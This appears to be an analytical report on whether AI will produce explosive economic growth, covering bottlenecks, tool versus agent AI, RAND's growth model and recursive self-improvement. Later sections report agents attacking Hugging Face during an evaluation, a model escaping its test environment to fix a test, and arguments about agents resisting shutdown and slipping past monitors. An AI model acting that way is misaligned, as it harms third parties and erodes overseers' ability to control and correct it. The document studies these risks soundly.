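The effect of cyber incidents on growth is harder to assess. Losing 3 percent of output to them every year would make people poorer, but would lower the growth rate only in the year the losses began. The incidents would keep growth down only if the share lost rose every year or if they made firms afraid to use AI.

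The fifth condition fails if research has slow steps. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, contrasts software with drugs and computer chips. An AI system can write a program, then test and revise it thousands of times on a computer, whereas a new drug or chip has to be tested physically. Faster progress in software might therefore do little to speed up technology as a whole.

### The economy in 2026

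So far, the American economy looks much as Moll and Imas would expect. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much the boom in data-centre spending has raised GDP. By November, construction had raised it by only about 0.3 percent, because companies import most of the equipment. The total was about 0.6 percent when he included the rise in share prices that came with the boom. Furman thinks AI has also begun to raise productivity a little, but he calls the signs debatable and leaves them out of his estimate.

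Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, reviewed the evidence for the Federal Reserve, mostly in June. They found that AI use was growing rapidly, but that most firms used it little or not at all. Its effect on productivity still appeared small, and they attributed the recent pickup in productivity growth to causes that predate generative AI. In August, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the share of firms saying they used AI had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, based on a Census Bureau survey that asks whether they have used it in any business function in the past two weeks.

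Economists disagree about how to interpret the productivity figures. In February, Erik Brynjolfsson argued that a take-off was finally visible, while Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo found AI "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson is known for the idea of a productivity "J-curve", in which firms that adopt a major new technology first spend time and money on training and reorganisation, so measured productivity dips before it rises. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, consider the data consistent with the early part of such a curve, because investment in AI has surged while productivity growth has stayed near its historical average. However, the data would look the same at this stage if AI never raised productivity much.

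The effects on employment also look small. Carollo and colleagues call them somewhat mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. The Hindustan Times article casts doubt on AI as the cause of the gap, because firms would have had to start shedding young workers as soon as the first version of ChatGPT appeared, long before it could replace anyone.

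AI should have had its largest effect on software by now, and software is the clearest example of a bottleneck. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. The harmonic-mean formula gives this result if coding is a little over a third of the work needed to release a program. Downloads did not rise to match, which suggests that demand for new software is a further limit.

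In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that total pay for programmers has not noticeably risen, although economists would expect a rise if AI made programmers much more productive. He argues that even accelerating progress in mathematics and coding need not change the wider economy soon.

### When AI can do the remaining tasks too

The most important reply is that today's bottlenecks are tasks that AI can't do yet. In the harmonic-mean example, the limit of 2 on output lasts only until AI can do the second task too. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth, including production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules it out.

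Growth might also rise a lot before AI can do every task. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* takes Davidson's model of AI takeoff and permanently caps the share of tasks that AI can automate.

| Ceiling on automation | Peak growth of world output | Years of double-digit growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | None |
| 40% | 12% | 2044–2049 |
| 60% | 23% | 2038–2048 |
| 80% | 44% | 2038–2052 |
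| 95% | 71% | 2037–2084 |

Epoch AI, a research group, found an even larger effect in its own model, where growth may exceed 20 percent when AI has automated just 30 percent of tasks. These rates are much higher than Moll and Imas consider likely, partly because people in such models reinvest the extra output. But they also depend on how much the unautomated tasks hold back the rest, which nobody has measured for an economy where capable AI is widespread. With a ceiling of 40 percent, the boom would end in about five years, so it would not be a lasting phase shift.

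Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* raises a different objection to Jones and Tonetti's model. In the model, new ideas improve productivity at every kind of task, but real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks because removing those would earn the most money. If human testers held up every software release, a program that replaced them would be extremely valuable, and many companies would try to build it.

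This is a strong argument about the long run, and Moll and Imas don't deny that growth could explode eventually. Their claim is about the next 10 to 15 years. It would be wrong only if AI took over most of the remaining work within that time, including work that needs robots, physical tests or official permission. The incentive to remove a bottleneck may be enormous, but drug trials would still take time because researchers have to wait for patients to recover.

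### What GDP leaves out

National accounts might also miss part of AI's effect. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) points out that companies often record the cost of training a model as an everyday expense, not an investment, although the model may be useful for years. GDP figures can therefore understate AI's wider productivity gains, while overstating its immediate contribution because they count the large sums spent on data centres.

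Trammell's more fundamental criticism is that measured growth can depend on the order in which goods become plentiful. GDP measures prosperity well if people divide their spending among goods in the same proportions however rich they are, but if the proportions change, the order matters. Suppose two countries end up with the same goods, but robots make furniture cheap in one country while people still spend a lot on it, and in the other only after people have shifted their spending to other things. The first country records more growth.

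Trammell thinks it is a mistake to trust GDP for comparing possible futures, even though countries with higher GDP really are more prosperous today. He argues that with robots that can build more robots, prosperity could explode without an explosion in GDP, or the reverse could happen. Moll and Imas also accept that GDP may not capture all the benefits of AI. They could therefore be right about GDP even if the technological half of an economic phase shift happens.

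### Why forecasters stay apart

Almost all economists expect growth below 3 percent a year, while people in the AI industry often forecast double-digit growth. They disagree mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about AI itself. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and members of the public about three scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. According to Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, all the groups gave the scenarios broadly similar probabilities, but when they assumed rapid progress, only the AI industry insiders expected growth above 4 percent.

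Attempts to resolve the disagreement have failed. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2100. The median superforecaster gave this a 5 percent chance, and the median AI expert 25 percent. Participants then read each other's arguments and could win rewards for predicting what the other group would say. Afterwards, the experts' median was still 25 percent, and the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5 percent.

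The institute then recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI to study the dispute more thoroughly. They spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts still didn't converge.

The Asterisk essay, written by a sceptic, attributes this to weak arguments on both sides. Jones and Tonetti's model, for instance, produces runaway growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so it doesn't settle which to expect. When new evidence is weak, people reasonably stay close to their prior beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience that has little to do with AI. Moll and Imas suspect that AI insiders generalise from the unusual places where they work, or find the mathematics of growth too elegant to doubt. But economists may also be generalising from the past two centuries, when no leading economy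 grew anything like this fast.

Better data may not soon show whether AI will lead to explosive growth. In Princeton's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), a set of webinar slides, the economist Nick Bloom notes that an economy heading for explosive growth and one that weak links will hold back could be difficult to tell apart for many years.

Some of the participants have bet on the result. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill and two others win if American real GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. The rise is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. They have staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and a partner. At those odds, MacAskill's side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of such growth above 20 percent, so he could accept it and still think he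 will probably lose. He might want better odds than that, since the money would matter less to him in a much richer world.

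## Whether rapid growth needs AI that acts on its own

MacAskill and Moll have bet on how fast the American economy will grow, whatever kind of AI does the work, but the kind matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to build. If tools could speed up growth many times over while people decided each step, the world could have an economic phase shift without giving machines much freedom to act. Otherwise, anyone who wanted that growth would have to accept at least task agents, and perhaps systems that are harder to control.

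### Why tools tend to become agents

In the early 2010s, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to explain the idea of AI as a tool. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive. Karnofsky thought very capable AI could work like Google Maps and would be far safer that way.

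The independent researcher Gwern replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outcompete such tools, partly because they are faster. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. As the program improves, the person slows it down more and adds less. In "advanced chess", where people play with help from programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the programs' suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people now do little more than prepare openings.

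Chess suits this argument unusually well because everyone agrees on what counts as winning, whereas the owners of a company may disagree about what they want from it. A person who sets the aim could therefore still be useful long after a person who approves every step has become a hindrance.

Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. For example, a program that has to find a material's melting point to within a thousandth of the possible range needs roughly a thousand measurements if it takes them at random temperatures. If it can choose each temperature based on the last result, it can halve the remaining range every time and needs about ten. Similarly, AlphaGo reached professional level by studying human games, but became superhuman only by playing against itself.

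However, many of the choices Gwern counts as actions happen entirely inside a computation. One example is attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives some words of its input more weight than others. A chatbot makes a great many of these choices and still stops at the end of its reply. So this part of the argument gives developers a reason to build systems that choose what to compute or measure, but not necessarily to let them run a company.

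Gwern's simplest argument is that people want results more than advice, just as a traveller wants to arrive more than to get excellent directions. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but expects the commercial pressure for them to remain. This seems right, and the growing use of coding agents supports it.

### Powerful AI without agency

Some researchers want to resist that pressure. According to Sytsma (2025), in the RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, the physicist Max Tegmark favours controllable tools, which he thinks could bring great advances in health care, climate and development without the existential risks of unbounded general AI.

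Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a more specific design, Scientist AI, in 2025. One part generates theories to explain observations and estimates how likely each theory is to be true. Another part uses these theories to answer questions and gives a probability for each answer. Developers would train the system to explain the world rather than to please people or achieve particular outcomes. It could help human scientists, and it could also guard against harm from AI agents by estimating how risky an agent's next action is and blocking it if the risk is too high.

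Such a system might be better at science than any person. It would make each researcher more productive without adding any researchers. For example, it might give an excellent estimate of how likely each of 500 compounds is to slow a disease, but people would still have to decide which ones to make, run the trials and build the factory.

That gain is limited by the time people need to understand and judge the system's answers. If a scientist needs an hour to assess an answer that would have taken them a 40-hour week to work out, the system can make them at most 40 times as productive. The century of progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would need roughly 600 times as much research effort, so without AI researchers, each human researcher would have to become hundreds of times as productive.

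The obvious way around the limit is to write a short program that reads each answer, submits the next question and sends instructions to an automated laboratory. Together, the tool and the program are a task agent. The online post *Tools want to become agents* adds that the tool itself might recommend this step. If someone asks it for the best plan that uses all the resources they control, those resources include the tool, so the best plan may be to let it act.

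A person could refuse to connect the tool to the laboratory, or could connect it but limit what the laboratory may do. The result might well be safer than an agent trained to get results by any means. Scientist AI therefore looks more promising as a way to supervise an economy of task agents than as a replacement for them.

### RAND's two worlds

Sytsma, an economist at RAND, used a growth model to estimate how much faster an economy would grow if AI could act on its own. The model covers an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only makes human researchers more productive. In "Agent World", AI systems can also work as employees and researchers, and firms can add more of them by buying hardware. Output in the two worlds is:

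Tool World: *Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *L*)^0.65

Agent World: *Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × (*L* + ω*N*))^0.65

*K* is capital, *A* is technology, *L* is the number of human workers, *N* is the number of AI agents, and ω is how much work an agent does compared with a person. With 100 people and 50 agents that each do the work of two people, Agent World has the equivalent of 200 workers. Its output is 57 percent higher than Tool World's with the same capital and technology.

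Technology improves through research:

annual increase in *A* = constant × *R* × *A*^0.45

*R* is research effort. In Tool World, it is the number of human researchers multiplied by a boost from their tools. In Agent World, it is the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researchers, where each AI may count as several people.

The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware firms have bought. Sytsma assumes that hardware prices fall by 15 percent a year, to about 4 percent of their 2025 level by 2045. From some point between 2026 and 2030, cheaper hardware also lets each unit run more agents, between 1.4 and 26 times as many in 2045. He calls this self-replication, although firms still pay for the hardware that runs every agent.

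Many of these quantities are guesses, as Sytsma acknowledges, so he ran 1,000 simulations with different values. The most important ranges were:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Work done by one agent, compared with one worker | 1–10 |
| Research done by one agent, compared with one researcher | 1–20 |
| Boost from tools to each human researcher | 10–90% |
| Share of output spent on computing hardware | 0.3–10% |
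| Computation needed to run one agent | 100–100,000 petaflop-days |

A petaflop-day is the amount of computation a computer does in a day at 10^15 operations a second. The results depended most on how much computation an agent needs, followed by spending on hardware and the productivity of AI researchers.

| World | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045, compared with no AI |
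|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

By 2045, Agent World's output is on average 3.55 times Tool World's. A minority of runs with explosive growth account for much of this difference. An economy that grew at Agent World's median rate for 20 years would be only about 1.65 times as large as one that grew at 2 percent.

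At the mean rate of 5.8 percent a year, output doubles in about 12 years. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense requires a four-year doubling, or growth of almost 19 percent a year, so the average Agent World doesn't reach even that. Growth is moderate in a typical run even though AI can do any job, and the median rate falls within the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline.

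### The 90 percent threshold

Growth is far higher in runs where agents make up at least 90 percent of researchers. Sytsma reports that by 2045 annual growth in these economies is over 30 percentage points higher than in Tool World, though he puts the advantage at 25 or more points in his summary and above 15 in his introduction. Economies where fewer than a quarter of researchers are agents gain very little. He concludes that cautious, partial use of agents might capture only a fraction of the benefits.

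His explanation is that progress gets harder as technology advances, and only an enormous research workforce can keep up. But the threshold also depends partly on arithmetic. The next table shows how much research effort each share represents if the number of human researchers stays the same and each agent does as much research as a person.

| Agents as a share of researchers | Agents per human researcher | Research effort, compared with humans alone |
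|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1 | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 | 10 times |
| 99% | 99 | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 999 | 1,000 times |

Adding enough agents to raise their share of research from 10 to 50 percent slightly less than doubles total research effort. Going from 50 to 90 percent multiplies it by five, and beyond 90 percent the increase has no upper limit. A high share mostly reflects how many agents an economy can afford. Replacing nine out of ten researchers with agents wouldn't produce the same growth, because total effort wouldn't change.

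In about 2 percent of runs, Tool World grows faster than Agent World, by around 0.1 percentage points a year. Sytsma attributes this to agents in these runs being inefficient and short of hardware. Another cause may be that, in the printed equations, tools boost human researchers in Tool World but not in Agent World, so a small number of weak agents may not make up for the loss. If researchers kept their tools in both worlds, adding agents could hardly reduce growth.

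### What the model builds in

Sytsma calls Agent World's advantage unsurprising, because he defines Tool World as an economy limited by its human population. The equations restrict tools further. Only researchers benefit from them, so AI that let an accountant do twice as much work would not directly raise Tool World's output. The boost to each researcher also stays the same for 20 years, however much AI improves. The small gain from tools, 0.2 percentage points a year, therefore largely follows from these assumptions.

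Sytsma makes much more favourable assumptions about agents: they can replace people perfectly, they never cause harm, and firms adopt them without disruption. Sytsma notes that growth in Agent World would probably be significantly lower if AI complemented human workers instead of replacing them.

The hardware assumptions are less generous. Sytsma uses an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, which makes a person's working year equal to about 87 petaflop-days. If his range for AI agents also covers a year's work, the most efficient agents roughly match the brain, and the least efficient need about a thousand times as much computation. Erdil and Besiroglu's main assumption was that AI would be as efficient as the brain, which helps explain why they found that growth could reach 30 percent a year.

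Sytsma also misdescribes how his formula treats the difficulty of finding ideas. He writes that a positive exponent on *A* means that each further increment of technology takes more research, but in the formula it means that each takes less. If technology reaches four times its original level, each researcher adds 1.9 times as much to it as before. Percentage growth does get harder, because each researcher's addition, as a share of the existing technology, falls to 47 percent of what it was.

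The simulations appear to follow the formula rather than the description. Without AI, a positive exponent gives average technological growth of about 1.1 percent a year, which matches the figure Sytsma reports, while a negative one gives about 1.0 percent. He also raises the exponent by up to 0.03 to represent agents getting in each other's way, but in the formula a higher exponent makes research easier.

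The size of the exponent matters more than its label. With Sytsma's exponent, research effort has to multiply by only about 1.5 each time technology doubles to keep technology growing at the same percentage rate. With the estimates that Erdil and Besiroglu use, it would have to multiply by between four and nine, depending on how one measures technology. Sytsma's choice makes growth easier in both worlds, but it helps Agent World more because many more researchers work there.

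Two of the ranges are also inconsistent. The maximum number of people whose work one AI researcher can do is 20 in the list of parameters but 10 in the main text. The yearly loss in hardware's value is listed as 15 percent in one passage and 10 percent in another. The difference for AI researchers could noticeably change the averages, since their productivity was among the factors that mattered most.

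Sytsma describes his worlds as extremes and expects reality to fall between them. The cases in between matter because growth might accelerate when AI does only slightly more than half of all labour.

Sytsma also calculates how much Tool World's other advantages would have to be worth to make up for its lower output. The total through 2045 is 1.2 to 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output, depending on how much people dislike risk. He considers this a modest requirement if the alternative carries a risk of human extinction. But the calculation ends in 2045, and the cost of staying with tools would probably keep growing after that.

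### Agents that install themselves

Sytsma assumes away the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Agents might speed up adoption because, unlike electric motors in a factory, they could do much of the work of reorganising a firm themselves. An agent could read a firm's procedures, connect its software, move its records and run the new system alongside the old one until the results matched. If it could use the same email and programs as an employee, the firm would have less to reorganise.

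Using agents would only remove delays that consist of work. For example, a company might need four years to plan a change, rewrite its software and retrain its staff, then another two to reach an agreement with insurers and get official approval. If agents did the first four years of work in a month, adoption would still take just over two years. That is much faster than the decades that electricity took, but the pace would still depend on the slowest institutions.

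The company would also have to give the agents access to its systems and permission to change them. Faster adoption may therefore require more autonomy than production does, because a robot can make parts safely in a fenced-off area, while an agent reorganising an office has to work within it.

### How much research AI already leads

AI companies are a good place to see how much decision-making people hand over to AI, since their staff know the technology well and can adopt it quickly. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, they had run for less total time than people worked. OpenAI also says it has built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few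 days.

Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of these agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' work. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher that can set its own research questions by March 2028, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic uses a different measure, rating its research on a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the work reached the top level, at which AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop and deploy a solution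 without human involvement.

The share of work that AI leads is much smaller than the share of code it writes. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. People can therefore hand over most of the coding while still leading most of the work.

Neither company's figures can confirm the other's. A laboratory could keep three agents running for every employee while its employees still lead all the research. An agent that spends all night on a failed experiment still adds to OpenAI's total of agent workdays. Both companies assess themselves, and they have reasons to appear advanced to investors and careful to governments.

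In May, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. METR criticised the staff survey for its small sample and imprecise questions, and said Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. That omission matters because acceleration might become self-sustaining while people still make the important decisions.

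Anthropic's oversight figures, also from August, support Gwern's point about speed. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month, too many for people to approve individually. Software screens every action before it happens and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Other software checks the agents' records afterwards, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week go to a person. Staff still decide the purpose of the research, though they have given up control of individual steps.

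### Delegated autonomy and goals of its own

In Sytsma's equations, as in the simpler production function, an AI system's work counts whether or not the system has goals of its own, meaning goals that nobody assigned and that would persist after an assignment ended. Rapid growth therefore doesn't obviously need AI with such goals, though it may need AI with delegated autonomy, which is the freedom to choose the steps of an assignment.

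AI that pursues assigned goals may be hard to distinguish from AI that acts on its own, because the instrumental convergence thesis applies to assigned goals too. An agent assigned to cut a shipping company's fuel costs over the next ten years would do better with more computers, wider access to the company's systems and no risk of being switched off. It might seek all of these even though the company only asked for lower fuel costs.

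Drexler's reply starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly capable system can have almost any goal. If so, its goal can be limited in scope and time. Taking over resources or escaping control may do almost nothing to help achieve such a goal.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance each day that somebody switches the agent off. Complete protection from shutdown would raise the agent's chance of finishing a one-day job from 99.9 to 100 percent, and its chance of reaching a ten-year goal from 2.6 to 100 percent. The ability to resist shutdown is therefore far more useful for the long goal.

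But even an agent with a short job might break a rule for a small benefit if doing so had no downside. OpenAI paused some of its training after agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an assigned evaluation in July. Drexler's reply therefore suggests that a long campaign for power is less likely, but it doesn't show that an agent with a limited task will respect its limits.

Training may also produce habits that outlast any single task. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This is worrying, but the model was still trying to do its assigned job. Evidence of a separate goal would be stronger if the same system sought the same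 thing across unrelated assignments, even after this stopped helping with any of them.

Drexler doesn't claim that limited tasks remove the danger. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". His reply also wouldn't apply if an investor told a system to make as much money as possible, because that goal has no time limit.

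Firms could limit how long agents act on their own by giving them one month's work at a time and having a person approve the next month. Reviewing a billion agents for an hour each would take a billion hours a month, or the full-time work of about seven million people. That is a small fraction of the world's workforce, so a fast-growing economy could supply enough reviewers. But an agent that ran around the clock would have done about 720 hours of work since its last review. A reviewer with one hour to check it could easily miss that the agent had started pursuing something nobody asked for.

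## Whether faster AI research would spread to the economy

At the leading AI companies, agents already do much of the research that produces their successors. This could make AI improve faster and faster, but the rest of the economy would speed up only if the acceleration lasted and the new AI were good at more than AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model both conditions in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

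### When progress speeds up by itself

In their model, better algorithms let a company train a more capable AI system with the same computing power, and that system then helps researchers find still better algorithms. This loop may not produce the explosion that Good expected, because it fades if each round of improvements makes the next one harder to find and the new AI doesn't help enough to make up for it.

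Algorithmic efficiency rises when it takes less computing power to train a model to a given level. Between 2019 and 2026, the computing power needed to train a model that matches GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of about 700.

Suppose efficiency is 100 and researchers add 10 units a year, which is growth of 10 percent. Once efficiency reaches 200, adding 20 units a year keeps growth at 10 percent, adding 15 slows it to 7.5 percent, and adding 30 raises it to 15 percent. Growth therefore accelerates only if a 1 percent rise in efficiency increases the yearly improvement by more than 1 percent, meaning that the elasticity of the yearly improvement with respect to efficiency exceeds one. The acceleration is self-sustaining if this happens while the number of people, the computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed.

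Efficiency affects the yearly improvement in two ways. It changes how hard the remaining research is, and it makes AI more capable, which adds research effort. Adding the two effects gives the condition

*d* + *e* × *m* × *c* > 1

Here *d* is the direct effect of efficiency on the yearly improvement when research effort stays the same. The other letters are the steps of the loop: *c* is how much capability rises when efficiency rises by 1 percent, *m* is how much research effort rises with capability, and *e* is how much the yearly improvement rises with effort. The steps multiply because each passes on only its own share of the change before it. Subtracting *d* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *d* gives

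*e*/(1 − *d*) × *m* × *c* > 1

The division works only if *d* is below one, and economists have found that it is in industries from farming to computer chips. The first factor, *e*/(1 − *d*), is the return to research. It is the same as λ/φ in the equation for ideas, and Erdil and Besiroglu estimate it at about 0.32 for American technology as a whole.

### A threshold of 15 percent

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research on AI algorithms at about 1. They assume that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year and that research effort, measured by staff and computing power, has also roughly tripled. At that return, once algorithms become 15 percent more efficient, the remaining problems are harder, and researchers need 15 percent more effort to keep up the same pace of progress.

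They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, 1 percent more computing power has been associated with a rise of about 0.065 points. If a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score as much as an equal gain in computing power, *c* is 6.5, and algorithms must become about 15 percent more efficient to raise the score by one point.

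The condition is then 1 × *m* × 6.5 > 1, so *m* has to be above 0.15. Each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent to make up for the greater difficulty of the next improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 percent more productive.

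Nobody has measured that gain directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it over a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. At 15 percent per point, the staff would have become about nine times as productive.

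At 9 percent a point, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs to sustain itself. An outside discovery that made algorithms 10 percent more efficient would lead to a further gain of about 5.6 percent, then 3.2 percent, and so on, until the total reached about 23 percent. Even at this strength, the loop would more than double the effect of everything else that improves AI.

### How firm the numbers are

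The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect differ widely. The table uses their other assumptions and varies only that rate.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
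| 3-fold | Initial training | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All of model development | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All of model development | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, a gain of 9 percent per point would be enough. The growth of research effort is also uncertain, because companies don't publish how they divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year, the return to research may be below 1 and the threshold above 15 percent.

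The capability figure assumes that a better algorithm helps small and large models equally, but some evidence suggests that large models gain more. The fourfold gain is the weakest input, because it comes from a staff survey and is very likely too high. It also applies only to people's own tasks, while research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour accounts for a third of research, as one estimate of spending suggests, making it four times as productive raises total research effort by only about 60 percent. That works out to 3 percent per point, a fifth of the threshold.

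Even so, Cunningham and colleagues expect the loop to get stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. Its 2025 Claude models did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

The 9 percent is also an average over 16 points. If researchers became only 1.25 times as productive over the first ten points and reached four times their starting productivity by the end, each of the last six points would have added about 21 percent. The loop would then already be above the threshold.

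### If AI did all the research

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) agree that the gains have not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. The 22 researchers include Bengio, fellow deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They focus on what would happen once AI could do all AI research.

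At that point, software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so whether progress accelerates depends only on the return to research. Historical data from three areas of AI research suggest a return of between 1.2 and 1.9. If the return stayed in that range and there were no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. If the return were exactly 1, as in the other calibration, progress would continue at the same pace.

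Testing new algorithms might well be another obstacle. If the tests must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an explosion. But researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and AI might improve those predictions. Training a large model can also take three months or more, however many AI researchers there are.

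In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) distinguishes two kinds of improvement. More capable AI can do a larger share of research tasks, while more efficient AI can use the same computing power to do more of the tasks it already handles. In his model, progress sustains its own acceleration only if both improve quickly, because neither can make up for the other. He finds that capability is probably improving fast enough and that efficiency is on the borderline. Acceleration sustains itself in 49 percent of his simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the result. That rate also has a large effect on the threshold in the table, so measuring it better would help more than building another elaborate model.

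### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

AI progress can be fast without being self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the difference with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. This number is the gain in AI research productivity from an improvement in AI, divided by how much harder that improvement makes further progress. Improvements multiply from one generation of AI to the next if the number is above one, and die out if it is below.

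Suppose a small advance in AI could make later research 3 percent more productive, but half the gain is lost because staff can't check the AI's ideas quickly enough. If the same advance makes further progress 2 percent harder, the reproduction number is 1.5/2, or 0.75. If the laboratory keeps four fifths of the gain instead, the number rises to 1.2. Doubling the staff and the computers would speed up progress in either case, but in Burtsev's basic model it wouldn't change the reproduction number.

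The time it takes to build a new generation limits how fast the gains can multiply. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and six months between generations, an initial gain can grow by a factor of at most 1.44 a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also treats this delay as central, and concludes that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Progress can still grow faster than exponentially without heading for infinity.

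Laboratories can also amplify each other's progress. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own, and improvements at the other add 0.4. Their combined number is 1.1, so gains multiply across the pair even though neither laboratory could sustain them alone. Secrecy reduces how much each laboratory's improvements help the other, which gives some support to Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's report.

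### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's report is the best outside evidence on how fast AI is now improving inside a leading company. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up.

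Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though METR considers that share very uncertain. If the pace of progress has doubled and the estimate is right, AI has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. In informal polls, staff said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, since respondents put little effort into them and a gain in one person's productivity doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The gap between the two figures is another reason to think the fourfold figure in the calibration overstates how much research as a whole has sped up.

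The doubling is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR gets only 1.4 when it includes every developer's models. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are counted. It could still be real, since those models are the ones doing the research, but outsiders can't check it.

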